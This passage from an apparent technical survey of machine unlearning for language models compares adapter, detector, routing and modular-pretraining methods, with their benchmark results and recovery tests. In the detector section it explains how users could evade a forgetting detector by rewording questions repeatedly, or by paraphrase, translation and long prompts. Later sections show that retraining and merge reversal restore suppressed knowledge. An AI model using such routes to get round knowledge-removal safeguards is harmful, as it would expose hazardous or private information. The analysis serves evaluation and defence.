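The table gives accuracy in percent after the last request. SOPO is the strongest of the other methods overall, but unlike O3 it had access to retained data. "New questions" are on the same topic as the forget set but were not used in unlearning.

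| Task | Model | Forgotten: training questions | Forgotten: new questions | Retained | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, 4 requests | SOPO | 29.6 | 27.9 | 89.7 | 76.8, 77.8 |
| | O3 | 9.3 | 14.0 | 91.1 | 78.5, 80.8 |
| TOFU, 3 requests | Original | 85.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 | 89.0, 86.3 |
| | SOPO | 34.5 | 40.0 | 80.2 | 86.7, 84.2 |
| | O3 | 15.5 | 19.7 | 84.9 | 88.8, 86.1 |
| CLINC150, 3 requests | Original | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 88.0, 88.7 |
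| | SOPO | 58.8 | 59.7 | 99.6 | 86.6, 86.0 |
| | O3 | 40.6 | 42.4 | 97.8 | 86.6, 89.0 |

O3 lost less than one point of utility on TOFU and forgot more than SOPO on all three tasks. GradDif, SOGD and EUL sometimes reached lower accuracy on forgotten material, but often by producing empty or repetitive text. O3 forgot least on CLINC150, where its accuracy on forgotten material was 10.3% after the first request, 50.5% after the second and 40.6% after the third. With five requests on TOFU, O3's accuracy was 85.2% on retained material and 17.0% on forgotten material, and it handled repeated requests much better than SOPO.

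O3 sometimes forgets too much. After two requests, it scored 12.8% on new WMDP questions about biological and chemical hazards, far below the 25% expected from guessing. On TOFU's truth-ratio test, Gao and colleagues report that O3 scored 0.865 after the third request. PO, an ordinary refusal method, scored 0.623 on the same test, whereas most methods in other studies score near zero on 10% of the authors, so the figures are probably not comparable across studies.

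### Misses and false alarms

The detector can miss a question about forgotten data and apply too little of the adapter, or it can wrongly apply the adapter to a harmless question.

Gao and colleagues give no rate for either, but they report AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen forgotten text as more like the forgotten data than a randomly chosen other text. It is above 99% for science questions. For the three TOFU requests, it is 97.8%, 92.5% and 93.0% when the other texts are about retained authors, so the detector is weakest where forgotten and retained text are most alike.

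An AUROC of 93% is compatible with many error rates. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a developer could choose a threshold that gives 15% misses and 15% false alarms, or one that gives 33% misses and 5% false alarms.

As an example, take a detector with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate that switches the adapter fully on or off. Suppose the model answers 85% of the forgotten questions correctly without the adapter and 15% with it. Overall accuracy on these questions is then

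0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 85% = 22%.

Suppose the model correctly answers 86% of questions unrelated to the forgotten data with the adapter off, and 20% with it on. A 2% false alarm rate lowers accuracy on these questions to 0.98 × 86% + 0.02 × 20% = 84.7%. If only 10 of every 1,000 questions concern forgotten data, the detector catches 9 of them and raises about 20 false alarms, so most questions that switch on the adapter are about something else.

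More unlearning requests make false alarms more common, because O3 uses the highest weight from any detector. With ten detectors that err independently, at least one raises a false alarm on 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% of harmless questions, and accuracy across all harmless questions falls to 74%. A user can also exploit missed detections by rewording a question repeatedly. If each rewording had an independent 10% chance of evading detection, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 88% of the time. The real figure would be lower because rewordings of the same question are not independent.

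Gao and colleagues tested the detector against one attack, which replaces characters in the input. After the third TOFU request, the attack lowered the detector's AUROC only from 93.0% to 92.2% and raised accuracy on forgotten questions from 15.5% to 17.4%. They conclude that the detector is hard to bypass, but paraphrases, translations and long prompts could be more effective attacks.

They are more cautious when discussing future work, where they say that RoBERTa performs worse than larger models on complex inputs and can't extract context from long ones. If a user asked a company to forget certain topics from her chat history, a RoBERTa detector couldn't handle the request. They suggest using the frozen language model as its own detector, though the scoring method might not suit a model built to predict the next token. *FIT to Forget* also names detector errors as a weakness of O3.

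*Rotation Control Unlearning* (2025), a successor to O3, keeps a detector but replaces O3's penalty with one on rotation axes. The detector's output sets the strength of the rotation, so the method still depends on detecting forgotten content correctly.

### Cost and recovery

O3 trains only 20 million parameters. The adapter takes 39 MB and the detector 1,450 MB, which together add 11.6% to the model's storage. Gao and colleagues put the extra computation at 5.6%. That figure seems to cover one detector, since a single pass through RoBERTa-large (about 355 million parameters) would account for nearly all of it. But every input must pass through the detectors for all unlearning requests. Ten detectors would add about 54%, and running them in parallel would reduce the delay but not the total computation.

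In the paper's relearning test, further training on related science questions raised O3's accuracy on new forgotten questions from 14.0% to 17.7%, while SOPO's rose from 27.9% to 58.2%. The test doesn't cover detaching the adapter. Gao and colleagues accept that outsiders can't know which model a company runs. They propose cryptographic proofs that each answer came from the unlearned system, but have not built them.

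### ALTER and token entropy

O3 sets one weight for an entire input. In *ALTER*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead choose a different part of the adapter for each token. They observe that a language model is usually uncertain around structural words such as "however" and more certain around words that carry facts. Unlearning should change the factual tokens and leave the structural ones alone.

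Their adapter has one shared matrix A and several matrices B, one for each topic to forget and one for retained knowledge. They measure the model's uncertainty at each token by Tsallis entropy,

S = (1 − Σ pᵢ^q) / (q − 1),

where the pᵢ are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. With q = 0.5, an even choice among four tokens has an entropy of 2, while probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.57. Above a threshold of 1.2, ALTER combines three of the forgetting matrices. At or below it, a trained router activates only the matrix with the highest weight.

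In the printed formula, the router's only input is the entropy, which it multiplies by a fixed weight for each matrix. Entropy is never negative, so the matrix with the largest weight would always rank first, whether the token concerned viruses or computer security. The real router must therefore use more information than the formula shows. Entropy alone also can't identify forgotten knowledge, because a model is just as certain about harmless facts.

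Training uses LoKU's inverted hinge loss on the forget set and an ordinary loss on retained data, which O3 does without. The results on WMDP and MMLU, as percentages of correct answers, are:

| Model | Version | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 71.2 | 45.3 | 62.1 |
| | Plain LoRA | 28.7 | 32.1 | 39.6 |
| | Several B matrices | 25.7 | 28.8 | 55.3 |
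| | ALTER | 24.4 | 25.6 | 57.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| | Plain LoRA | 34.2 | 32.1 | 37.4 |
| | Several B matrices | 27.1 | 26.3 | 54.1 |
| | ALTER | 24.4 | 24.0 | 56.4 |

ALTER lowers accuracy on both hazardous subjects to close to guessing and keeps most of the general knowledge. Most of the improvement over plain LoRA comes from using several B matrices, which raises MMLU by about 16 points on each model. Entropy guidance adds two or three points and increases training time by 25%. On the Harry Potter books, ALTER's overlap with the original wording is 9.6, close to the retrained model's 9.8, and MMLU falls from 46.3% to 44.6%.

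Chen and colleagues also enlarged the TOFU forget set in stages from 1% to 10%, and ALTER's utility stayed near the original model's.

### TULIP and the layer where an answer forms

*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also selects where to act for each input, but only during training. It changes the model's own weights, so it needs no detector after training and leaves no adapter to remove.

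The method came from an experiment with two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on all the TOFU authors and the other only on the retained ones. The second model correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about the forgotten authors, since many are ordinary words. When Kim and colleagues replaced its hidden representation at one layer with the first model's and ran the remaining layers, accuracy rose to 100%. Replacement at the last layer would succeed almost automatically, so it is more informative that replacement often worked at earlier layers, and that the earliest layer where it worked varied widely between inputs.

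They infer that the model forms an answer by some intermediate layer and that later layers only read it out, using general abilities that unlearning should preserve. Locating the boundary this way requires a retrained model, so TULIP estimates it with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate representation. The boundary is the earliest layer from which the forgotten token remains the top prediction through the last layer.

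At that layer, the loss is the squared cosine between the hidden representation and the output vector for the token. If these are (3, 4) and (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 0.36. Training pushes the two vectors towards a right angle. A second loss keeps the representations of retained text close to their original values at every layer.

After Llama-3.1-8B forgot 5% of the authors, forget quality was 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the next best method. It was still 0.81 on rephrased questions, which a detector like O3's could miss. Choosing a layer for each input did better than using the best single layer for the whole forget set. When the researchers added this per-input choice to RMU, its forget quality rose from 0.088 to 0.394, although they ran this test only once.

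The advantage was smaller elsewhere. With 10% of the authors forgotten, TULIP scored 0.72 on the 8-billion-parameter model but only 0.16 on a 3-billion one. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 42.7% to 26.7% with almost no drop in MMLU. In the biosecurity test, accuracy was still 37.0% after unlearning, and MMLU fell from 58.9% to 52.8%. Rounding the weights of the 8-billion model to 4 bits reduced its forget quality from 0.89 to 0.30, probably because TULIP's changes are so small that coarse rounding erases them.

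## Adapters designed to be taken out

EUL and the other forgetting adapters described so far suppress knowledge that the holder can still recover, usually by detaching the adapter. One advertised advantage of FUSED, a method for models that several organisations train together, is that this knowledge can be recovered. Other systems train the adapter on the removable data, so detaching the adapter deletes whatever only it had learned.

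### Overwriting a client's knowledge with FUSED

In federated learning, a server sends a shared model to many clients, such as hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the new weights, which the server averages. When a client withdraws, the operator may want to remove what its data contributed. *Unlearning through Knowledge Overwriting* (Zhong, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents FUSED, which is designed for cases in which the client might later change its mind.

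FUSED first looks for the layers that change most when trained on the clients' data. Every client trains the shared model for one round, and the server sums the absolute changes in each layer's weights for each client. It averages these sums across clients, giving clients with more data more influence, and selects the layers with the highest averages. In ResNet18, an image classifier, these were the last, second-to-last, sixth-to-last and eighth-to-last layers. Using a sum favours large layers, since 1,000 weights that each change by 0.01 total 10, while 100 weights that each change by 0.05 total only 5. Even so, selecting layers this way preserved more accuracy on the retained data than selecting them at random.

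The server then builds a sparse adapter for each selected layer. The adapter is a matrix of the same shape as the layer's weights, but only a small, random selection of its entries can change. The layer uses the sum of its frozen weights and the adapter. Only clients whose data should stay in the model receive the adapters and train them, each on its own retained data.

No loss pushes the model away from the forget set, as one does in EUL. FUSED relies on the tendency of neural networks to lose old knowledge when they train on something else. If g_f and g_r are the gradients of the loss on the forgotten and retained data, φ is the angle between them and p is the share of weights that can change, Zhong and colleagues estimate that one training step changes the loss on the forgotten data by

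ΔL ≈ −ηp‖g_f‖‖g_r‖ cos φ.

When the angle is more than 90 degrees, a step that lowers the loss on the retained data raises it on the forgotten data. This formula is of little use for explaining a fully trained model, because g_f is close to zero and the terms that the approximation leaves out matter more.

In the main experiments, 50 clients trained image classifiers, and one client had deliberately mislabelled its images. The table compares FUSED with retraining after the operator removed that client. The last column gives FUSED's computing time as a share of retraining time.

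| Test | Retained accuracy: retrained | FUSED | Forgotten accuracy: retrained | FUSED | Time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, LeNet | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 76 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 62 |

FUSED also cut the data each client exchanged with the server, for example from 42.7 to 0.98 megabytes with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The accuracy on forgotten data is weaker evidence of unlearning than it looks. A retrained classifier could hardly score as low as 0.04 on correctly labelled images, so the score presumably measures how often the model reproduces the wrong labels. With 49 honest clients, the original model may rarely have reproduced them either, and the main results don't include its score.

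Zhong and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which the clients' data overlapped. They gave one client all the CIFAR-10 images of one class and 90% of the images of another, and divided the rest of the data among the other clients. After the operator removed that client, accuracy on the class that only it had held was zero with every method. On the shared class, accuracy was 0.37 with FUSED and 0.38 with retraining, but between 0.06 and 0.14 with the three other methods. FUSED therefore preserved the remaining clients' contribution to the shared class about as well as retraining did.

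Its privacy results are less consistent. When the researchers made models forget a whole class of FashionMNIST, a membership attack scored 0.99 after FUSED and 0.27 after retraining. On CIFAR-100, it scored 0.10 after FUSED and 0.66 after retraining. Lower scores mean less leakage, so these results don't support the claim that FUSED protects privacy as well as other methods.

Detaching the adapters restores the original model. This would help an operator if a hospital left during a contract dispute and later rejoined, or if a client suspected of sabotage turned out to be innocent. Without a reversible method, the operator would have to train the model on that client's data again. But FUSED does little for a patient who wants her records removed, since the operator keeps the model that learned from them.

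FUSED also needs every client that holds retained data to cooperate. Halving the data lowered retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 0.67 to 0.65, so the clients may not need all of it.

### SISA with adapters

Chen and Yang compared EUL with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which retrains only the part of a system that a deleted example has influenced. In *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP*, Bannihatti Kumar, Gangadharaiah and Roth (2022) combined SISA with adapters in a version called SISA-A. They divided the training data into five shards and each shard into slices. For each shard, they trained an adapter on a frozen BERT model, one slice at a time, and saved a checkpoint after every slice. The five adapted models classify a new text by majority vote.

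Suppose there are five shards of 16 slices each, and someone asks to delete an example from slice 5 of one shard. The model's owner retrains that shard from the checkpoint saved after slice 4, which repeats 12 of the 80 slices, or 15% of the training. Ordinary SISA stores a full copy of BERT at every checkpoint, whereas this method stores only an adapter, which has 1% to 5% as many parameters.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues average the results over three tasks and report that SISA-A reaches 80.7% accuracy with 146 seconds of retraining, while full SISA reaches 83.3% with 1,733 seconds. But the original paper calls the slower system a deletion baseline, and it appears to be a single BERT model retrained on all the data. The figures therefore compare SISA-A with ordinary retraining, not with full SISA.

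The saving is about twelvefold, not the hundredfold that the paper's abstract claims. The difference may come from the results entry for film reviews, where the times are 1,580 and 147 seconds, a gain of 975%, but the paper lists 9,748%.

Even the twelvefold saving can't come from the shards and slices alone. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues tested 16 random deletion requests at a time. That many requests would affect nearly every shard, and the holder has to retrain each affected shard from its earliest affected slice, repeating roughly 70% of the training on average. The rest of the saving must come from something else, such as training fewer parameters or running the shards in parallel.

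SISA-A lost one percentage point of accuracy on film reviews, two on detecting duplicate questions and five on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A variant that trains only new final layers was 20 to 30 points worse. Accuracy also fell when there was little training data, perhaps because each adapter overfits the slice it is trained on.

A company can speed up deletion by putting data from the customers most likely to request it in the last slices. In a simulation, this made retraining several times faster than random placement did, and retraining time barely grew with the number of requests. But voting suits a fixed set of labels, and Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues say they cannot extend the method to models that generate text.

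### One adapter for each group of data

Fleshman and Van Durme, in *AdapterSwap*, apply a similar separation to text generators. They group an organisation's documents by who may read them and train a separate LoRA adapter on each group. A retriever turns each user's query into a vector and ranks the adapters by how well their documents match it. The system then attaches the best of those the user has permission to use.

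In the paper's example, a cardiologist and a hospital's finance officer both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on adapters trained on appointment notes and patient records. When the officer asks, the system doesn't attach the adapters that contain patient data, so the answer draws on payroll and supply costs.

AdapterSwap's retriever is safer than O3's detector, because when the retriever is wrong, it can only select another adapter the user is allowed to use.

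The experiments used about a million web pages from 21 sites, with one adapter per site, and four base models with about 7 billion parameters each. Fleshman and Van Durme gave the system the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. For the last column, they removed pages from the training data and retrained the adapter.

| Base model | Correct adapter | Adapter chosen by retriever | No access to correct adapter | Pages deleted, adapter retrained |
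|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 2.9 | 4.2 | 16.1 | 13.4 |
| Gemma | 1.7 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 1.9 | 28.2 | 15.4 |

Perplexities as low as 1.4 suggest that the adapters memorised many of their pages over ten passes through the data. An adapter that the holder retrains without a page contains nothing from that page, which is a stronger guarantee than any measurement could give. The perplexities confirm that the system works as intended, but they don't show whether a base model already knew some of the pages.

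The retriever chose the correct adapter for only 69% to 81% of the pages. The correct one was among its top three at least 93% of the time, but combining adapters often worked poorly. With Gemma, attaching the top two raised perplexity from 3.1 to 588.

To delete one page, the holder must retrain an adapter on the rest of that page's group, and groups averaged about 50,000 pages. Fleshman and Van Durme estimate that this takes up to 80 times less compute than fine-tuning on the whole collection. Smaller groups make deletion faster but require more adapters, while the total training time stays roughly the same.

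*Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs* (Grimes, Kuo and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes an adapter that confines the training updates from each individual document to a small set of parameters. A developer can remove any combination of documents immediately, without retraining, and can include a document for one query while excluding it for another in the same batch. Grimes and colleagues report strong unlearning on the TOFU benchmark, which suits the method well because its questions are about invented authors that the base model can't have already learned about.

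### Confining knowledge during pretraining

All these adapters are added to a base model that has already learned from a huge collection of text. A developer who wants to make some of that knowledge removable has to separate it while training the base model.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls which weights each piece of data can change. The model uses its whole network to make predictions, but a mask blocks some of the gradients computed in the backward pass of training. For example, the developer can let text about viruses change only a reserved group of neurons, then delete those neurons after training.

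A small example shows why this can work even if the developer fails to label some of the text. Suppose a model predicts *a* + *b*, where *a* is an ordinary weight and *b* a reserved one, both starting at zero. The correct answer for any biology text is 2. The developer labels one text as biology, so training on it changes only *b*, which becomes 2. When the model next trains on an unlabelled biology text, its prediction is already right, so neither weight changes. Deleting *b* removes the knowledge. If the developer had instead filtered the labelled text out of the training data, training on the unlabelled one would have changed *a* to 2.

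Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. It depends on the order of the texts. If the unlabelled text had come first, a and b would each have risen to 1, and deleting b would have left half of the answer behind.

In tests on a model trained on children's stories, gradient routing removed stories about forests more thoroughly than filtering whenever some of those stories were unlabelled. It also made the model worse on other stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering resisted relearning best. Another method, DEMix, gave the forest stories their own expert network and used a separate one for all other stories. It failed unless every forest story was labelled, because the unlabelled ones trained the network the researchers intended to keep.

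The researchers then trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and sent the gradients for 20 virology-related tokens to 80 reserved neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss more on general text (1.94) than on virology text (1.69). After 32 steps of repair on general text and some retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text, which correspond to perplexity increases of about 20% and 3%. A 20% increase in perplexity doesn't establish that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, although Cloud and colleagues describe the removal as successful.

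Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method. Their version, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of training text differently:

- Text labelled for removal changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text can change every weight.

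The researchers measured how much the ordinary weights still learned from unlabelled text by trying to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model. Its training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

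In a more realistic test, researchers removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They had reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each block for biology. At the same general performance, the model performed worse on biology than models trained on filtered data, but it took 5% to 6% more computation to match the general performance of a model trained on unfiltered data.

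Shilov and colleagues then trained the models on biology until each performed as well on it as a model whose biology knowledge had not been removed. This took 50 steps after RMU, which changes the weights of a finished model, 325 after filtering out the biology articles, and 350 after either selective gradient masking or filtering out both biology and related subjects. Part of the masked model's resistance to relearning came from its slightly weaker general performance. When they allowed for this, its later progress matched that of the model trained without biology articles.

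The knowledge returned about as slowly as if the model had hardly seen the data, which is much better evidence of deletion than low accuracy on questions about the forgotten material. But the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so Shilov and colleagues used loss as a substitute.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several removable modules in one model. The method, GRAM, adds the modules at the start of pretraining. The experiments cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Removing a module approximates a model trained on filtered data, so a developer can offer different users different abilities. Producing five such versions by filtering would take five training runs, while GRAM takes one, which accounts for the fivefold saving that Roland and colleagues report.

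### When removal is deletion

Detaching a module deletes data only under three conditions:

1. The base model never learned from the data.
2. No other module learned the same information.
3. The holder destroys every copy of the module.

The last condition covers more than one file. In the SISA-A example, every checkpoint saved after slice 4 is influenced by the deleted example, so the holder has to destroy all of them. AdapterSwap fits its retriever to sample documents from each group, and the holder must refit the retriever if a deleted document was one of them. Anyone who has merged an adapter into the base model must also replace the merged weights.

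GRAM and selective gradient masking may fail this condition by design. Shilov and colleagues suggest keeping the complete model for trusted users, such as medical researchers, and giving everyone else the reduced one. A company that does this has only suppressed the knowledge, but outsiders who download the reduced model lack the removed part and would have to teach it the knowledge again or find that knowledge elsewhere.

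### A fact that appears in two documents

Suppose a hospital's clinical adapter learned from a letter that a patient has epilepsy, and its billing adapter learned this from an invoice. The hospital deletes the letter and retrains the clinical adapter. If a user with access to both adapters asks about the patient, the retriever may now choose the billing adapter, which can still reveal the diagnosis.

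Whether the unlearning has failed depends on what the patient asked the hospital to remove. If she asked it to remove the letter, the unlearning has succeeded, because a model retrained without the letter would also have learned the diagnosis from the invoice. In FUSED's test with overlapping data, one goal was to keep what other clients had contributed. But if she asked for her diagnosis to be removed, the hospital must find and delete both documents. This gets harder with more copies. A search with an independent 90% chance of finding each of five documents finds all of them only 59% of the time.

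Isolating each document in its own parameters doesn't solve the problem. In TOFU, two answers about the same author may contain the same fact, so removing the parameters for one question could leave the fact in the parameters for the other.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a training method that uses each text's identifier to assign it a set of neurons for memorising it. Repeated copies of a text have to use the same neurons, and the method isolated memorisation less effectively when half of the repetitions had inconsistent identifiers. Two documents that state the same fact in different words would normally have different identifiers.

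Gradient routing handles repetition better because it isolates a subject instead of a document, and the reserved weights can absorb texts that the developer failed to label. But the evidence for absorption comes from subjects with many labelled examples, such as biology or an entire language. A patient's diagnosis may appear only two or three times, which gives the reserved weights little chance to learn it before an unlabelled copy changes the other weights.

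### Data that the base model has already seen

Destroying an adapter doesn't remove a fact that the base model also learned in pretraining. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues make this objection to SISA-A, which can't forget anything from BERT's original training text. The problem could also affect AdapterSwap's experiments, because they use web pages from a public collection and the base models also learned from web text.

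A holder of the model can check whether the base model learned from the deleted documents by detaching every adapter and comparing its loss on those documents with its loss on similar ones that it can't have seen. A clearly lower loss on the deleted documents would suggest that it had. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, since the model might know a fact without having memorised the document. The base model is least likely to know the deleted material when it consists of private records written after the model's training ended.

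Gradient routing and GRAM can make pretraining data removable, but only in categories the developer chooses before training starts. A developer who reserved weights for virology could later remove much of what the model knows about viruses. But if a person asked the developer to remove her biography, which the model had learned from ordinary web pages, there would be no module for it to remove.

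## Recovery after the adapter is merged

The effect of a forgetting adapter can still be reversed after the adapter is merged into the model's weights, even though no separate part remains to detach. Anyone who has the adapter can undo the merge, and someone with only the merged model can often restore the knowledge with a little more training. Compressing the model to 4 bits to save memory can also undo unlearning that changed the weights only slightly.

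### Undoing the merge

Suppose the original matrix W₀ has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The adapter has rank one, with the column B = (1, 2) and the row A = (−1, 0.5), so BA has the rows (−1, 0.5) and (−2, 1). The merged matrix is

W′ = W₀ + BA, with the rows (1, 1.5) and (−2, 4).

Subtracting BA from W′ recovers W₀, whose first row is (1 + 1, 1.5 − 0.5) = (2, 1) and whose second row is (−2 + 2, 4 − 1) = (0, 3). With LoKU, recovering W₀ requires both the starting adapter and the trained one.

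Someone with only W′ can't do the subtraction, because many pairs of originals and adapters add up to W′. For example, W′ could also have come from an original with the rows (0, 1.5) and (−2, 4) and an adapter that adds 1 to the top left entry. Destroying the adapter therefore offers some protection if no copy of W₀ remains.

If W₀ is public, as with Llama-2, anyone can get the original weights without reversing the unlearning. But when a hospital privately fine-tunes a public model on patients' letters and then makes it forget some of them, the public weights don't contain the letters, so the hospital has to destroy its fine-tuned weights from before the unlearning.

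Keeping the original model secret may not prevent recovery either. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) showed that a model's original weights can be recovered from a small number of versions fine-tuned from it with LoRA. A developer who publishes several versions of a secret model, each with a different forgetting adapter merged in, could therefore reveal the original.

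### Measuring change inside the model

A low score on forgotten questions doesn't show how deeply unlearning has changed a model. A small change near the output can ruin the answers while the earlier layers compute almost the same vectors as before. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, therefore compared hidden representations before unlearning, after it, and after further training. They used four diagnostics:

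- **PCA similarity.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a layer's representations vary most. The similarity is the cosine between the main direction in the original model and in the changed one. If these are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.6.
- **PCA shift.** This measures how far the average representation has moved within the plane of the original model's two main directions. A move of 3 along one and 4 along the other is a distance of 5. Averaging over all layers gives the *mean PCA distance*.
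- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA).** This measures whether the same inputs still resemble one another. Suppose three inputs have the representations 1, 0 and −1. If unlearning changes these to 2, 0 and −2, the pattern is the same and CKA is 1. If it changes them to 1, −2 and 1, the two inputs that were furthest apart are now identical, and CKA is 0.
- **Fisher information.** As in LoKU, this is the average squared gradient for each weight. A general fall means that small changes to the weights now have less effect on the model's predictions.

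Xu and colleagues call forgetting *reversible* if brief further training brings performance on the forget set back to nearly its original level, and *irreversible* if a large drop remains. They limit the training data to the size of the forget set, so "irreversible" means only that this much training didn't restore performance. Forgetting is *catastrophic* if performance on the retain set also collapses, and the ideal is irreversible forgetting that isn't catastrophic.

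A single unlearning request hardly changed Yi-6B's representations, and PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1. With two of the six methods, one pass over the forget set restored accuracy to about 77%, compared with 78.9% originally.

The researchers also made the model forget 100 sets of scientific abstracts and computer code, one after another. The table shows the results for gradient ascent at three learning rates (the step sizes used in training). Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. The researchers used the forget sets themselves as the relearning data.

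| Learning rate | Forget accuracy: unlearned | Relearned | Retain accuracy: unlearned | Relearned | Mean PCA distance: unlearned | Relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Unlearning made the model useless at all three rates, but the model recovered almost completely at the two lower ones. Accuracy alone would not have predicted this difference, but the PCA distance was more than ten times as large at the highest rate, where the model didn't recover.

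However, no single distance threshold works for every model. In the same paper, Qwen3-14B recovered from 48.4% to 77.0% on the forget set after a distance of 40.4, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near zero after a distance of only 33.9. A developer would have to calibrate the measure for each model by running the relearning tests that it might otherwise replace.

Tests that don't train the model can miss knowledge that is still recoverable. In another run with 100 requests, accuracy on the forget set fell to zero. Accuracy stayed at 0.03% or less under jailbreak prompts, paraphrases, worked examples from the forget set and compression to 4 bits, but further training raised it to 78.2%.

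### Recovery or new learning?

Training on the forget set can also teach the model the material again. After relearning, some models scored as high as 83.8% on the forget set, above the original 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have usefully reorganised the models' features, but a simpler explanation is that the models had trained on the same text again.

They also tried relearning with other data, starting from the model whose accuracy had fallen to zero:

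| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Training on unrelated text raised accuracy on the forgotten abstracts from zero to 65.7%, although that text can't have taught the model the abstracts. Some of this recovery may be ordinary language ability returning. The accuracy figures appear to count correctly predicted tokens, and the TULIP experiments showed that a model can predict many tokens in a text it has never seen. The comparison doesn't include a retrained model, which would show how much of the recovery this explains.

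Xu and colleagues found one candidate for the ideal kind of forgetting, using gradient difference with a technique that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 51.4% on the retain set. Training on unrelated text then raised forget-set accuracy only to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the qualifier is justified because they tried to reverse it only with unrelated or retained text. In their main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set had restored performance. The 14-point loss on the retain set is also considerable, since the forgetting is supposed to leave other knowledge intact.

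### Training on some facts and testing on others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that distinguishes recovery from new learning. The developer unlearns a set of independent facts, then splits it at random into two parts, T and V. An attacker trains the model on T and tests it on V.

Suppose T includes the year of one historical event and V includes the year of another. Knowing the first year doesn't help work out the second, so training on T can't teach the model the answers in V. If accuracy on V rises well above guessing, the answers must still have been in the weights. Training on T reveals them because unlearning had suppressed both T and V, and weakening the suppression for one tends to weaken it for the other.

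Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning have zero mutual information with it. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had lost the founding year should end up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can measure this mutual information directly in a large model, so accuracy on V serves as an estimate.

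The researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They tested three collections of facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of historical events, general exam subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. A fourth collection contained random birthdays for invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. In each case T had 628 questions and V had 157. Unlearning used plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so that a method couldn't succeed by disrupting only one format. The main results cover models that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

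The *recovery rate* is

(accuracy of the unlearned model on V after training on T) / (accuracy of the original model on V after the same training).

The recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% with every method. If the original model scored 80%, a rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored about 70% after recovery. A model that knows nothing would still score 25% by guessing among four options, which would be a recovery rate of 31% in this example. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the unlearned model would have recovered about 83% of what the original knew.

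Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical years until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of the forgotten knowledge.

On the birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. As a control, the researchers took a model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on those in T. Its best score on V was 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% means the unlearned model did little better than this control.

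One explanation is that fine-tuning adds knowledge in a shallow way that later training can easily reverse. This is tentative, because Deeb and Roger tested only one such dataset. It fits the doubt Blanco-Justicia and colleagues raised about testing EUL on freshly fine-tuned data, a doubt that also applies to the many adapter tests on TOFU.

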